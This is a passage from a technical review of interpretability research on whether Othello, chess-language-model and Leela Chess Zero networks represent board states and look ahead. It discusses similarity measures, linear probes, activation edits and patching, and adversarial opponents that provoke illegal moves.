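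Geographic distance has many possible confounds. Nearby towns often share a language and a climate and appear in the same news stories, so a network that arranged towns by any of these could score well against a map. A better set would include some nearby towns that differ in language and some distant towns that share one.

A moderate score is also hard to interpret. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* reports a correlation of 0.55 between the similarity matrices of people and an image-classifying network. To find out what produced this agreement, the researchers had to compare the individual dimensions of the two representations.

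### Easy features dominate the score

Even with well-chosen items, RSA gives most weight to whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what matters most for behavior. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular digit was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard answer only about 5%.

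A small calculation shows how this affects RSA. Take four inputs, one for each combination of the two answers. In a network that has learned both tasks, let the squared distance between two activations be 10 if only the easy answers differ, 1 if only the hard answers differ, and 11 if both do. Each row below covers two of the six pairs:

| Answers that differ | Network that learned both tasks | Easy task only | Hard task only |
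|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The network that learned both tasks has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the easy-task network and 0 with the hard-task network, although it solves the hard task perfectly.

Lampinen and colleagues found much the same in trained networks. Networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

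The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to take up more of the variance. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more than one way. To tell whether two inputs differ, a network might check that at least one is on but not both. Or it might run two separate checks, one for the first input being on without the second and one for the reverse, and answer yes if either succeeds. These methods produce different intermediate activity, so networks that always give the same answers can have different matrices.

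A comparison between Othello-GPT and the true board could run into this problem. It is easy to tell from the list of moves which squares are occupied, but hard to tell who owns each disc. A network might therefore score well mainly by tracking occupied squares.

Qian and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing only the directions that separate two categories, but this requires knowing which categories matter. Interventions do not fully solve it either. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with methods such as regression, so they may never test a weakly represented feature. A strong edit may also overwhelm other features that normally contribute to the output, making one mechanism look like the only one.

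Homomorphic encryption, an extreme case, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, so a system can use information that leaves no recognizable pattern in its activity. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such inefficiency may lead brains and networks to use simpler formats.

### Different matrices for equally good codes

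Two systems can also have different matrices even when neither has an advantage over the other. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode a position on a circle, such as the direction an animal is facing. The neurons have evenly spaced preferred directions, and each responds most strongly to its own and does not respond at 90 degrees from it.

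If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, an animal facing north activates only one of them. The same is true of the other three compass points, so north is as dissimilar from east as it is from south. Now turn all four preferences by 45 degrees. An animal facing north activates two neurons equally, one of which also responds to east, and neither of which responds to south. If $\varphi$ is the angle of the turn and we measure similarity by multiplying the activities unit by unit and adding the results, the similarity between neighboring compass points is

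$$\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi$$

which rises from 0 to 0.5 as the angle goes from 0 to 45 degrees. A linear readout can recover every direction perfectly in both cases. The two codes are equally good for any task that treats all directions alike, although they would not be if the compass points had some special importance. A difference between two matrices is therefore weak evidence that one system has information the other lacks.

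### Digit networks with different internal organization

Networks can give the same answers and score as similar on RSA and CKA, yet divide the work among their units differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. In the networks with ordinary training, many units responded to several digits. Other networks had an extra training objective that pushed units to respond alike if they responded most strongly to the same digit, which produced separate groups of specialized units. Both kinds of network identified about 98% of digits correctly.

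To compare their organization, the researchers treated each unit as a point and placed units with similar responses close together. They then measured how well the resulting cloud of units from one network could match the shape of another's. The table gives averages over 20 training runs of each kind, with the similarity scores measured against ordinary networks:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with grouped units |
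|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of unit organization | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

RSA and CKA are poorly suited to detecting whether individual units are specialized, because they depend on relations between the activations for different images. Rotating the activations can turn two specialized units into two that each respond to a mixture of features, but it leaves the distances between images unchanged.

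The difference in robustness is less certain than the difference in organization. It is statistically significant when averaged over the three strongest levels of blur, but not at any one of them. The extra objective also sharpened the units' responses and changed their connections, so those changes, rather than the grouping, may have made the networks less robust. The researchers devised the measure of organization themselves and have not yet checked it against known differences between circuits in a brain and a model.

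Bertram and colleagues also found that in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring RSA and CKA scores close to their maximum. Two networks with equal scores might both represent a board accurately, but researchers who know how one network uses that representation cannot assume that the other works the same way.

### Rotating one game's board onto another's

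The fact that rotations preserve distances can also be useful, because two representations may look unrelated only until one is rotated. *MetaOthello* trained a network on standard Othello and on a relabeled version with the same rules, in which each token stands for a different square. Linear probes could read the board in both games, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no higher than random directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The researchers then looked for the rotation $R$ that best brings one set of directions, $A$, onto the other, $B$:

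$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert A R - B \rVert_F$$

After this step, which statisticians call Procrustes alignment, the similarity was 0.98.

That figure needs a baseline, because the rotation has a lot of freedom when it only has to match 192 directions in a 512-dimensional space. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same procedure. By Garg's formula, 0.98 covers 94% of the distance from 0.68 to 1.

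The researchers also tested whether the network could use rotated activations. They fitted a single rotation to activations from both games, then applied it at one layer while the network processed a standard game. The network predicted the corresponding moves of the relabeled game almost perfectly, except when they applied the rotation at the last layer. Without the rotation, it did worse on those moves than random guessing. This is much stronger evidence of a shared board than a similarity score, because the later layers had to compute moves from the rotated activations.

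In a separate experiment, the games had different rules but the same labels. The researchers took probe directions from standard Othello and used them to edit the board in another game. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the other game's own probe, even for the variant in which trapped discs disappear. For that variant, the two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67, so the score was a poor guide to the fact that they were almost interchangeable.

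### Agreement among language models trained on Othello

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) used alignment to argue that language models in general learn the Othello board. They trained seven models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, on lists of moves. They then gave pairs of models the same games and aligned one model's activations with the other's. One version of the alignment used known matches between activations from the same position, and the other inferred the matches. For seven pairs drawn from six of the models, the cosine similarity after alignment ranged from 69% to 97%.

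This agreement between models adds to the evidence from probes on a single network. The models differ in size and design, and the alignment used no labels for the squares, so the agreement cannot be an artifact of one design or of a probe trained to find a board. We would expect such agreement if every model had learned the board.

But Yuan and Søgaard aligned the models only with each other, not with the true board. Anything all the models encode would raise the score, including the number of moves so far and the latest move. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that such easy features could account for much of the agreement. The comparison also needs a baseline, such as the score for untrained networks. The 0.68 from *MetaOthello* would not be a suitable baseline, because Yuan and Søgaard's alignment had to fit far more points.

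The models in the comparison were also poor at the game. They were trained on only 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their top predictions on randomly generated games were illegal moves. Training on the full set of random games reduced the error rate to below 0.1%, but the alignment scores come from the weaker models, so whatever those models shared did not include a reliable ability to predict legal moves.

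Yuan and Søgaard offer some more direct evidence about the board's layout. In two examples from their best models, the square whose vector is closest to the predicted move's vector is also next to that move on the board. However, every Othello move lands beside an existing disc, so neighboring squares might have similar vectors simply because players often use them in close succession. A more direct test would compare differences between activations with differences between the true boards, using only positions reached after the same number of moves.

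## Chess language models: board probes and illegal moves

Chess is harder to track than Othello. An Othello disc never leaves its square, and each square is either empty, mine or yours. Chess pieces move and capture one another, and each square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either color. Whether a move is legal can also depend on a piece at the far end of the board, because no move may leave the player's own king under attack. Castling, a joint move of the king and a rook, also depends on whether either piece has moved before, which the board does not show.

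The notation can add to the difficulty. The Universal Chess Interface (UCI) format gives each move as a starting square and a destination, such as g1f3 (letters are columns and numbers are rows), without naming the piece. After white plays g1f3, f3e5 and e5c6, identifying the piece on c6 as a knight requires tracing it back to g1, where a knight begins the game.

### Prompting with a starting square

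Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, used this notation to test whether a model tracks the board, without needing a probe. They trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 games, then gave it the beginning of a new game plus the starting square of the next move and checked which destination it predicted. For example, after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, white's bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1 after "f1", it may be tracking the wrong kind of piece on f1, since bishops move only diagonally. If it predicts g2, it may have lost track of the white pawn there.

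The test used 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game. The network's top choice of destination was legal 97.7% of the time when the prompt named the piece that the player moved, and 91.9% of the time when it named another piece that could have moved. A network that derived its answers only from the board and the rules would have little reason to do worse on the other pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the gap to the training games, which consist of sensible moves, while the other pieces often had no sensible move. A network trained on only 15,000 games scored 74.0% and 65.5% on the two kinds of prompt.

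Naming a legal destination requires knowledge of both the board and the rules. To test piece tracking more directly, the researchers trained another version in which the letter of the moving piece came before a random 15% of the moves. They could then prompt the network with "N" and see which square it gave for a knight. When they asked about the kind of piece that the player moved next, the network always named the square of a movable piece of that kind. For other kinds, it did so in 99.6% of cases. This is good behavioral evidence that the network tracks pieces, but the test does not check the whole board, because one correct square is enough to pass. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) instead trains networks directly on the board state. That is a fair way to compare designs, but it cannot show whether a network trained only to predict moves learns the board.

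### Probing for 13 states per square

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Li and colleagues had obtained poor results with an Othello network trained on 132,921 human games, and Karvonen suspected that this was too few. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") and read one character at a time. Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not replaying memorized games.

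For each square $i$, a linear probe computes

$$P_i = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_i)$$

where $x$ is the activation of 512 numbers, $W_i$ is a table of 512 × 13 weights, and softmax turns the 13 weighted sums into probabilities. Following the Othello work, Karvonen labeled pieces as mine or yours, and trained separate probes for white's and black's moves. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one. On networks with random weights they reached about 75%.

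An accuracy of 99.6% per square still means about one wrong square for every four boards ($64 \times 0.004 \approx 0.26$), and one misplaced piece can make a move illegal. The 75% for random networks is high largely because so many squares are empty. Karvonen also reports a score for each kind of piece that penalizes both missed pieces and false alarms, and the gap between trained and random networks is wider on this score. For example, the score for the opponent's knights was 0.986 in the trained 8-layer network and 0.494 in the random one.

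The random network may be too weak a baseline, as it was for Othello. Ordinary chess notation names the piece and its destination, so a record of which piece last arrived on each square would recover much of the board without tracking when pieces leave. That record would be a stricter baseline than random weights.

Human players also vary in skill, and a network that predicts their moves can benefit from estimating it. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. Karvonen trained probes on activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and 69.3% of the time on its random counterpart.

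### Deleting a piece and raising the skill

To test whether the network uses its board, Karvonen took 5,000 positions, found a piece that the network was about to move, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. The list of moves stayed the same. Karvonen then drew five moves from the edited network and checked them against both the real board and the board without the piece. These are the shares of legal moves for the 16-layer network:

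| | Real board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

A network could do well in the last column by avoiding the deleted piece, so the 92% is weaker evidence than the Othello edits, which also had to make new moves legal. Comparing the two columns is more informative. After the edit, more of the network's moves were legal on the altered board than on the real one, so at least 6.6% of them must have been legal only on the altered board. One such move could be a queen moving onto the square that the deleted pawn had occupied. Random damage would be unlikely to produce such moves. In one example, though, the edit also made a probe's reading of the other pawns less distinct.

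Davis and colleagues, whose large-scale deletions gave similar results, also describe an edit that removes no pieces. After e2e4 d7d5, their network gave 75.8% of its probability to white's e4 pawn capturing the pawn on d5. They edited the activations as though black had played e7e5 instead, which would leave the e4 pawn blocked with nothing to capture. The network then gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn. This is only one example, but the e4 pawn was still on the board, so the network had to combine the edited position with a rule to stop moving it.

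Karvonen also steered skill, using the average activation in 2,000 games between strong players minus the average in 2,000 games between weak ones. Against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, roughly 1300 Elo, adding this difference raised the 16-layer network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. The benefit was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where adding the difference raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the network treats a random opening as a sign of weak players and therefore predicts weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

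Weak play therefore does not show that the network has lost track of the board. Illegal moves need a different explanation, because in the training data even games between weak players contain none.

### Soundness and opponents that look for errors

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set out to provoke illegal moves. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a list of moves $s$, and $m(s)$ the move the network chooses. The network is sound if

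$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal list $s$ after which a legal move exists. A sound network may ignore most legal moves, provided that it never chooses an illegal one. Soundness thus avoids the 1% probability threshold that complicated the compression and distinction tests for Othello. It is also a worst-case standard: a single illegal reply disproves it, and no number of legal replies can prove it.

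The researchers trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games, and three contained games played by people or by Stockfish. The methods were next-token prediction, prediction of all legal moves at once, and each of these with a board probe trained alongside the network. In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

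Each network then played black against opponents that made only legal moves. The most effective one looks one move ahead. For each of its legal moves $a$ it computes

$$f(a) = \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

which is the highest probability that the network $M$ would give to any single illegal reply $b$, and it plays the move with the largest value. The other opponents chose the move that most misled a board probe, the move the network considered least likely, the move it considered most likely, or a random move. The table gives the share of 1,000 games in which each opponent drew an illegal reply from two networks trained on next-token prediction. One learned from 10 million random games and the other from 16 million human games on Lichess. The familiar openings came from each network's own training games.

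| Opponent's choice of move | Random games, familiar opening | Human games, familiar opening | Human games, 20 random opening moves | Human games, 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97.2% | about 38.5% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| Least likely | 51.6% | about 7% | 16.5% | 37.4% |
| Most misleading to the probe | 54.1% | about 6% | 8.0% | 24.5% |
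| Most likely | 17.2% | 28.7% | 20.3% | 35.1% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. Some of these figures look worse than they are because they count games instead of moves. The Lichess network's moves were legal 99.85% of the time in ordinary tests, and at that rate it would make at least one illegal move in about 7% of games with 50 replies. The 10.7% failure rate against random play is therefore not very surprising, but the 38.5% rate against the searching opponent is. The rise after unfamiliar openings is the more serious finding. It resembles the failure of the Othello network trained on championship games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network has not captured the abstract rules of chess.

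An "illegal reply" in this experiment includes declaring the game over too early, so the result for random games may contradict the Othello studies, in which training on random games helped, less than it seems to. Against the searching opponent, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly ended another 50.2%. Premature endings also explain most of the 28.7% in the table's last row, with actual illegal moves making up only 3.0 percentage points. About 70% of the Lichess games in the training data stop early, usually because someone resigns, so a network that predicts an early ending may be predicting human behavior correctly.

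No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and many of the networks also became extremely unreliable beyond that point. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract board independent of the game's length. The networks may also fail because they never learned to process later places in the list of moves, however good their boards were before then. The researchers trained another 24 networks with a different design, LLaMA, which encodes place in the list differently, and some of these played legally beyond 150 moves. The searching opponent still succeeded against the Lichess version in 65.9% of games with familiar openings, so the general finding does not depend on one way of encoding place in the list.

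The type of illegal move gives some idea of what went wrong. If a network tries to move a piece from an empty square, or moves its opponent's piece, its representation of the board is clearly wrong. More often, the network tried to move a piece that could not legally move, for instance because the king was in check, or made errors such as jumping over other pieces. These errors can come from an inaccurate representation of the board, but also from an accurate one combined with a poor grasp of the rules. The searching opponent produced these ambiguous errors more often than the other opponents did.

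### Evidence that the decoded board is not used

Balogh and Jelasity go further and argue that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in choosing the move. One reason is that the opponent targeting the probe made the probe less accurate, yet both networks in the table made fewer illegal moves against that opponent than against one that played at random.

They also compared the gradients of two errors, the probe's error about the board and the network's error in predicting the next token. Each gradient gives the direction of change in the activation that most quickly increases that error. If correcting the board also improved the prediction, we might expect the gradients' cosine similarity to be clearly positive. The averages for the 24 networks lay between 0 and 0.034, so the gradients were almost at right angles.

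Training a network together with a probe did little to help either. For the network trained on 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the searching opponent still succeeded in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without it.

Finally, the researchers checked whether the illegal moves that the probe-misleading opponent provoked would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. Many of them should have been if the network chose its moves from a mistaken board and the probe decoded that same board. But only 19.3% were legal on the decoded board for the Lichess network, and only 2.3% for the version trained with a probe. (The paper's text and its table caption describe these percentages in opposite ways, and only the caption's version fits the paper's conclusion.)

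### How strong that evidence is

The last result is the most striking, but it could also arise if a network used an accurate board and misapplied a rule, such as the rule against exposing its own king to check. The decoded board would then rule out the move even though the network had used that board to choose it. This explanation is plausible because so many of the errors were of kinds that an accurate board does not prevent.

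The gradients are weaker evidence than they appear, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.036 in absolute value. The two errors also have different sources: a network can reduce its prediction error by better predicting which of 30 legal moves the player chose, while the probe's error depends on the squares it classifies with low confidence. There is therefore no strong reason to expect the two gradients to align, even in a network that relies on its board representation.

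Joint training sometimes helped. After 60 random opening moves, the Lichess network trained with a probe failed in 34.3% of games against random play, versus 49.5% for the network trained without one. Against the searching opponent, it failed in 79.7% of games versus 86.4%, and it also did better against the other three opponents. These figures come from one network of each kind, so the difference might not recur in new training runs. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the network's representation of the board and its choice of move are independent.

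All this evidence also comes from the last layer, which Balogh and Jelasity's probes read just before the network converts its activation into a prediction. The board information there might be left over from earlier layers and no longer affect the prediction, as in the Othello networks of Hazineh and colleagues. Karvonen's results from editing one layer at a time in the 8-layer network fit this account. Without any edit, 41.0% of that network's moves were legal on a board missing the piece that the edits were meant to delete.

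| Edited layer | Legal moves after the edit |
|---|---|
| First | 7.7% |
| Second | 23.0% |
| Third | 47.6% |
| Fourth | 73.4% |
| Fifth | 85.5% |
| Sixth | 77.2% |
| Seventh | 56.8% |
| Eighth (last) | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer worked in most cases, but editing the eighth made almost no difference. A researcher who had tested only the last layer would have concluded that the network does not use its board representation. *MetaOthello* reports a similar result with its rotations and explains that a change to the final activation can alter how the network converts it into an output, but comes too late to change the computation that produced it.

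Late layers can also affect a model's choice of move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used activation patching on a 28-layer language model that plays a board game. The researchers took 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves and replaced one board's activation with the other's. At layer 25, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 when the activation came from an unrelated board. Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The researchers infer that the layer 25 patch transfers the content of the board. But if the model had already chosen its move by that layer, the patch would have transferred the choice, and activations from an unrelated board would still have rarely produced the other board's best move. To show that a network uses its internal board, an edit has to change that board without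 also supplying the move.

### An experiment that would decide

The disagreement is therefore about networks that nobody has yet compared under the same conditions. Karvonen's networks differ from Balogh and Jelasity's in size and notation. The network that Davis and colleagues edited is a closer match, with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers, and trained on human Lichess games in nearly the same notation. Its probes read the board best in layers 7 and 8. Because those edits worked, Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess network probably also uses a representation of the board before its last layer, though Davis and colleagues trained theirs on 94 million games instead of 16 million.

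Balogh and Jelasity published their networks and probes in *chess-models*, so researchers could test directly whether the networks use the board they represent. They would train new probes at every layer, using mine/yours labels, and edit one layer at a time. Some edits should make new moves legal, such as removing a pawn that blocks a rook, because a network could pass a test that deletes the piece about to move just by avoiding that piece. Random vectors of equal length would serve as a control. If edits in the middle layers produced the right legal moves and edits in the last layer did not, the argument that the board is unused would fail. If edits failed at every layer, the argument would be much stronger. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should try edits built from an encoding model, which worked in an Othello variant where probe directions had failed.

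The same experiment could explain the illegal moves. In each game where an opponent provoked an illegal move, researchers could decode the board from the layer where edits work best. If a relevant piece is missing or misplaced there, correcting it should prevent the illegal move. If the decoded board is already correct, the network has failed to apply the rules to it, and better piece tracking would not help.

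## Leela Chess Zero: future moves inside a playing agent

Chess models trained on lists of moves have to work out where the pieces are. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, receives the board as its input, so decoding the board from its activations isn't evidence of a world model. A better test is whether Leela represents what will happen next, which requires some grasp of how one position leads to another, as well as of the position itself.

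Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. The network's policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and its value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. To find out whether the network itself looks ahead, researchers switch off the search and take the policy head's most probable move. Any lookahead then has to happen within one pass through the network's layers.

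### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes to predict more than a hundred chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, ranging from whether a player still has both bishops to Stockfish's overall score for the position. At the tenth layer, the probes predicted Stockfish's score with an $R^2$ above 0.75. They also predicted many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the raw board, so the network had computed something that a weighted sum of its input could not provide.

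Some of these concepts concern the future, such as whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move. Probes could detect this threat, and they became more accurate from layer to layer. In all 12 of the extreme cases where a probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave out such a capture because Stockfish's search will find it, but AlphaZero's network seems to account for it.

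McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot rule out confounds or show that the network uses the information they detect. They also explain why intervening is difficult. If a queen is under attack but shields its king from check, moving the queen to safety exposes the king, so one edit to the board changes two concepts. Editing the activations instead avoids this problem but may put the network into an abnormal state, as with Othello.

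### How activation patching works

Activation patching reduces that risk by taking the new activations from a real run of the network on a nearly identical board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied it to puzzles with a single winning line. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 (first move), Black has to capture it with a pawn (second move), and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate (third move).

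Leela is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token with its own activation of 768 numbers. This lets researchers patch one square at a time:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability $p$ of the correct move.
2. Change one detail of the board so that the move no longer works, run the network on this corrupted board, and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activation of one square with the saved one.
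4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and record the new probability $p'$.

The effect is the drop in the log odds of the correct move:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

If the drop is large, that square's activation contained information that differs between the two boards and that later layers use.

The choice of corruption determines what the test can detect. Placing a pawn where it can capture the knight would change even a weak player's output. Jenner and colleagues therefore used a much smaller and weaker chess network to filter the corruptions, keeping only those that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network. A change that only the stronger network reacts to is more likely to matter because of its later consequences.

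### Evidence from the third move

The researchers used the same weak network to help select the puzzles. From 900,000 on Lichess, they kept those in which the weak network gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

In early layers, patching the corrupted square had the largest effect, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In late layers, the target square of the first move mattered most, because the policy head reads the move from there. In between, the target square of the third move became unusually important. Jenner and colleagues found that patching it at layer 10 of 15 (numbering starts at zero) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among all the remaining squares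 in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

Patching alone does not show that h4 matters as the destination of a future move. The square might matter because the rook already attacks it. The researchers therefore looked at how information moves between squares. In a transformer, it moves through attention heads, each of which computes a weight for every ordered pair of tokens that sets how much information passes from one to the other. With 64 squares as tokens, a head has 4,096 weights. In one head, L12H12, the weight for information passing from the third move's target square to the first move's target square was often large. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

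Other heads follow the way a piece moves. A "knight head", for example, connects squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the type of piece that would land on the third move's target square from reading that square. In 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the best evidence that Leela computes what a piece would do after a future move, because the effect depends on which piece will make that move.

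Finally, a probe predicted where the third move would end. It scores each square $y$ by combining the activation there, $h_y$, with the activation at the first move's target, $h_{t_1}$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) \propto \exp\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}\right)$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ are learned. The probe's accuracy peaked at 92%, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. As with Othello, random weights are an easy baseline to beat. A probe on the weaker network's activations would be a better baseline because it would show how often the third move can be predicted from simple features of the board.

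The puzzles are also unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move in 83% of them, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere, and there zeroing the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than zeroing all the head's other weights. The experiments therefore show that Leela looks ahead in some sharp tactical positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

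### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square often had a clear effect. Probes for the seventh move were much less accurate, though still better than probes on a random network. Head L12H12 also carried information back from these later moves, but mostly when the puzzle had a particular pattern of captures, and more strongly when it ended in checkmate. Another head was more active when the puzzle did not end in checkmate.

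Cruz collected 609 puzzles to test whether Leela considers more than one line. Each puzzle has two first moves that are about equally good, each with its own continuation. Patching the third move's target in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, as expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Leela processes candidate moves in parallel.

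Cruz cannot tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. L12H12 responds to similar patterns at moves 1 to 3 and at moves 3 to 5, so it is not limited to one fixed depth, but a network that had learned many tactical patterns might do the same. Either kind of network would represent moves that nobody has yet played, so the distinction matters less than it may seem for judging whether the network has a world model.

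### Solutions that the final output drops

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so their work doesn't show what happens when it plays the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined its failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), using the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passes the result to the policy head. This gives the move the network would choose if it stopped there. The readings are meaningful because playing these moves gives a progressively stronger player, with an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer, 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network.

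Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so the network could follow the winning line after it had begun.

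About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. The table compares the two groups:

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move on top one layer before the end | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Median probability of the correct move, one layer before the end | 26.2% | 46.9% |
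| Median probability of the correct move, final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Best accuracy of probes for the third move | 79% | 90% |

An intermediate layer might have found the right move by luck, since early layers favor captures and checks, and most solutions to the forgotten puzzles begin with one. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. They counted look-ahead as present when patching this square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares, and 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching met this criterion.

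They then tested whether the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead, using the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first one layer before the end. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% for zeroing all the other weights in that head. Also zeroing the matching weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because information can travel by other routes. The results show that Leela drops solutions that rely on look-ahead in many puzzles, but they don't establish this for all 8,648.

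### What the value head recognizes

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose. The researchers got this figure by playing each move and running the network again on the new board, so it does not show that the value head had identified the correct move when the network chose the wrong one. The value head mostly fails to detect the win until the correct move is played. At the puzzle position, it gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the correct move, the average rises to 75.6%.

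This also explains why the full engine does much better than the network alone. Its search plays the moves out and evaluates the resulting positions. With a budget of eight positions it solves 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 it solves 99.1%.

Leela seems to avoid these moves because it learned a preference that works in ordinary games and applied it to positions where it fails. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether training had penalized the moves. The policy head learns to match how often the search visits each move, so they ran the training search on the puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training would therefore have rewarded the solution if such positions had come up, which they probably never did.

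### Steering against safe play

To identify that preference, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's scores for concepts such as the safety of the player's king. If $c(s)$ is the score in position $s$, $s_m$ the position after move $m$, and $\pi(m)$ the probability a layer gives that move, then

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

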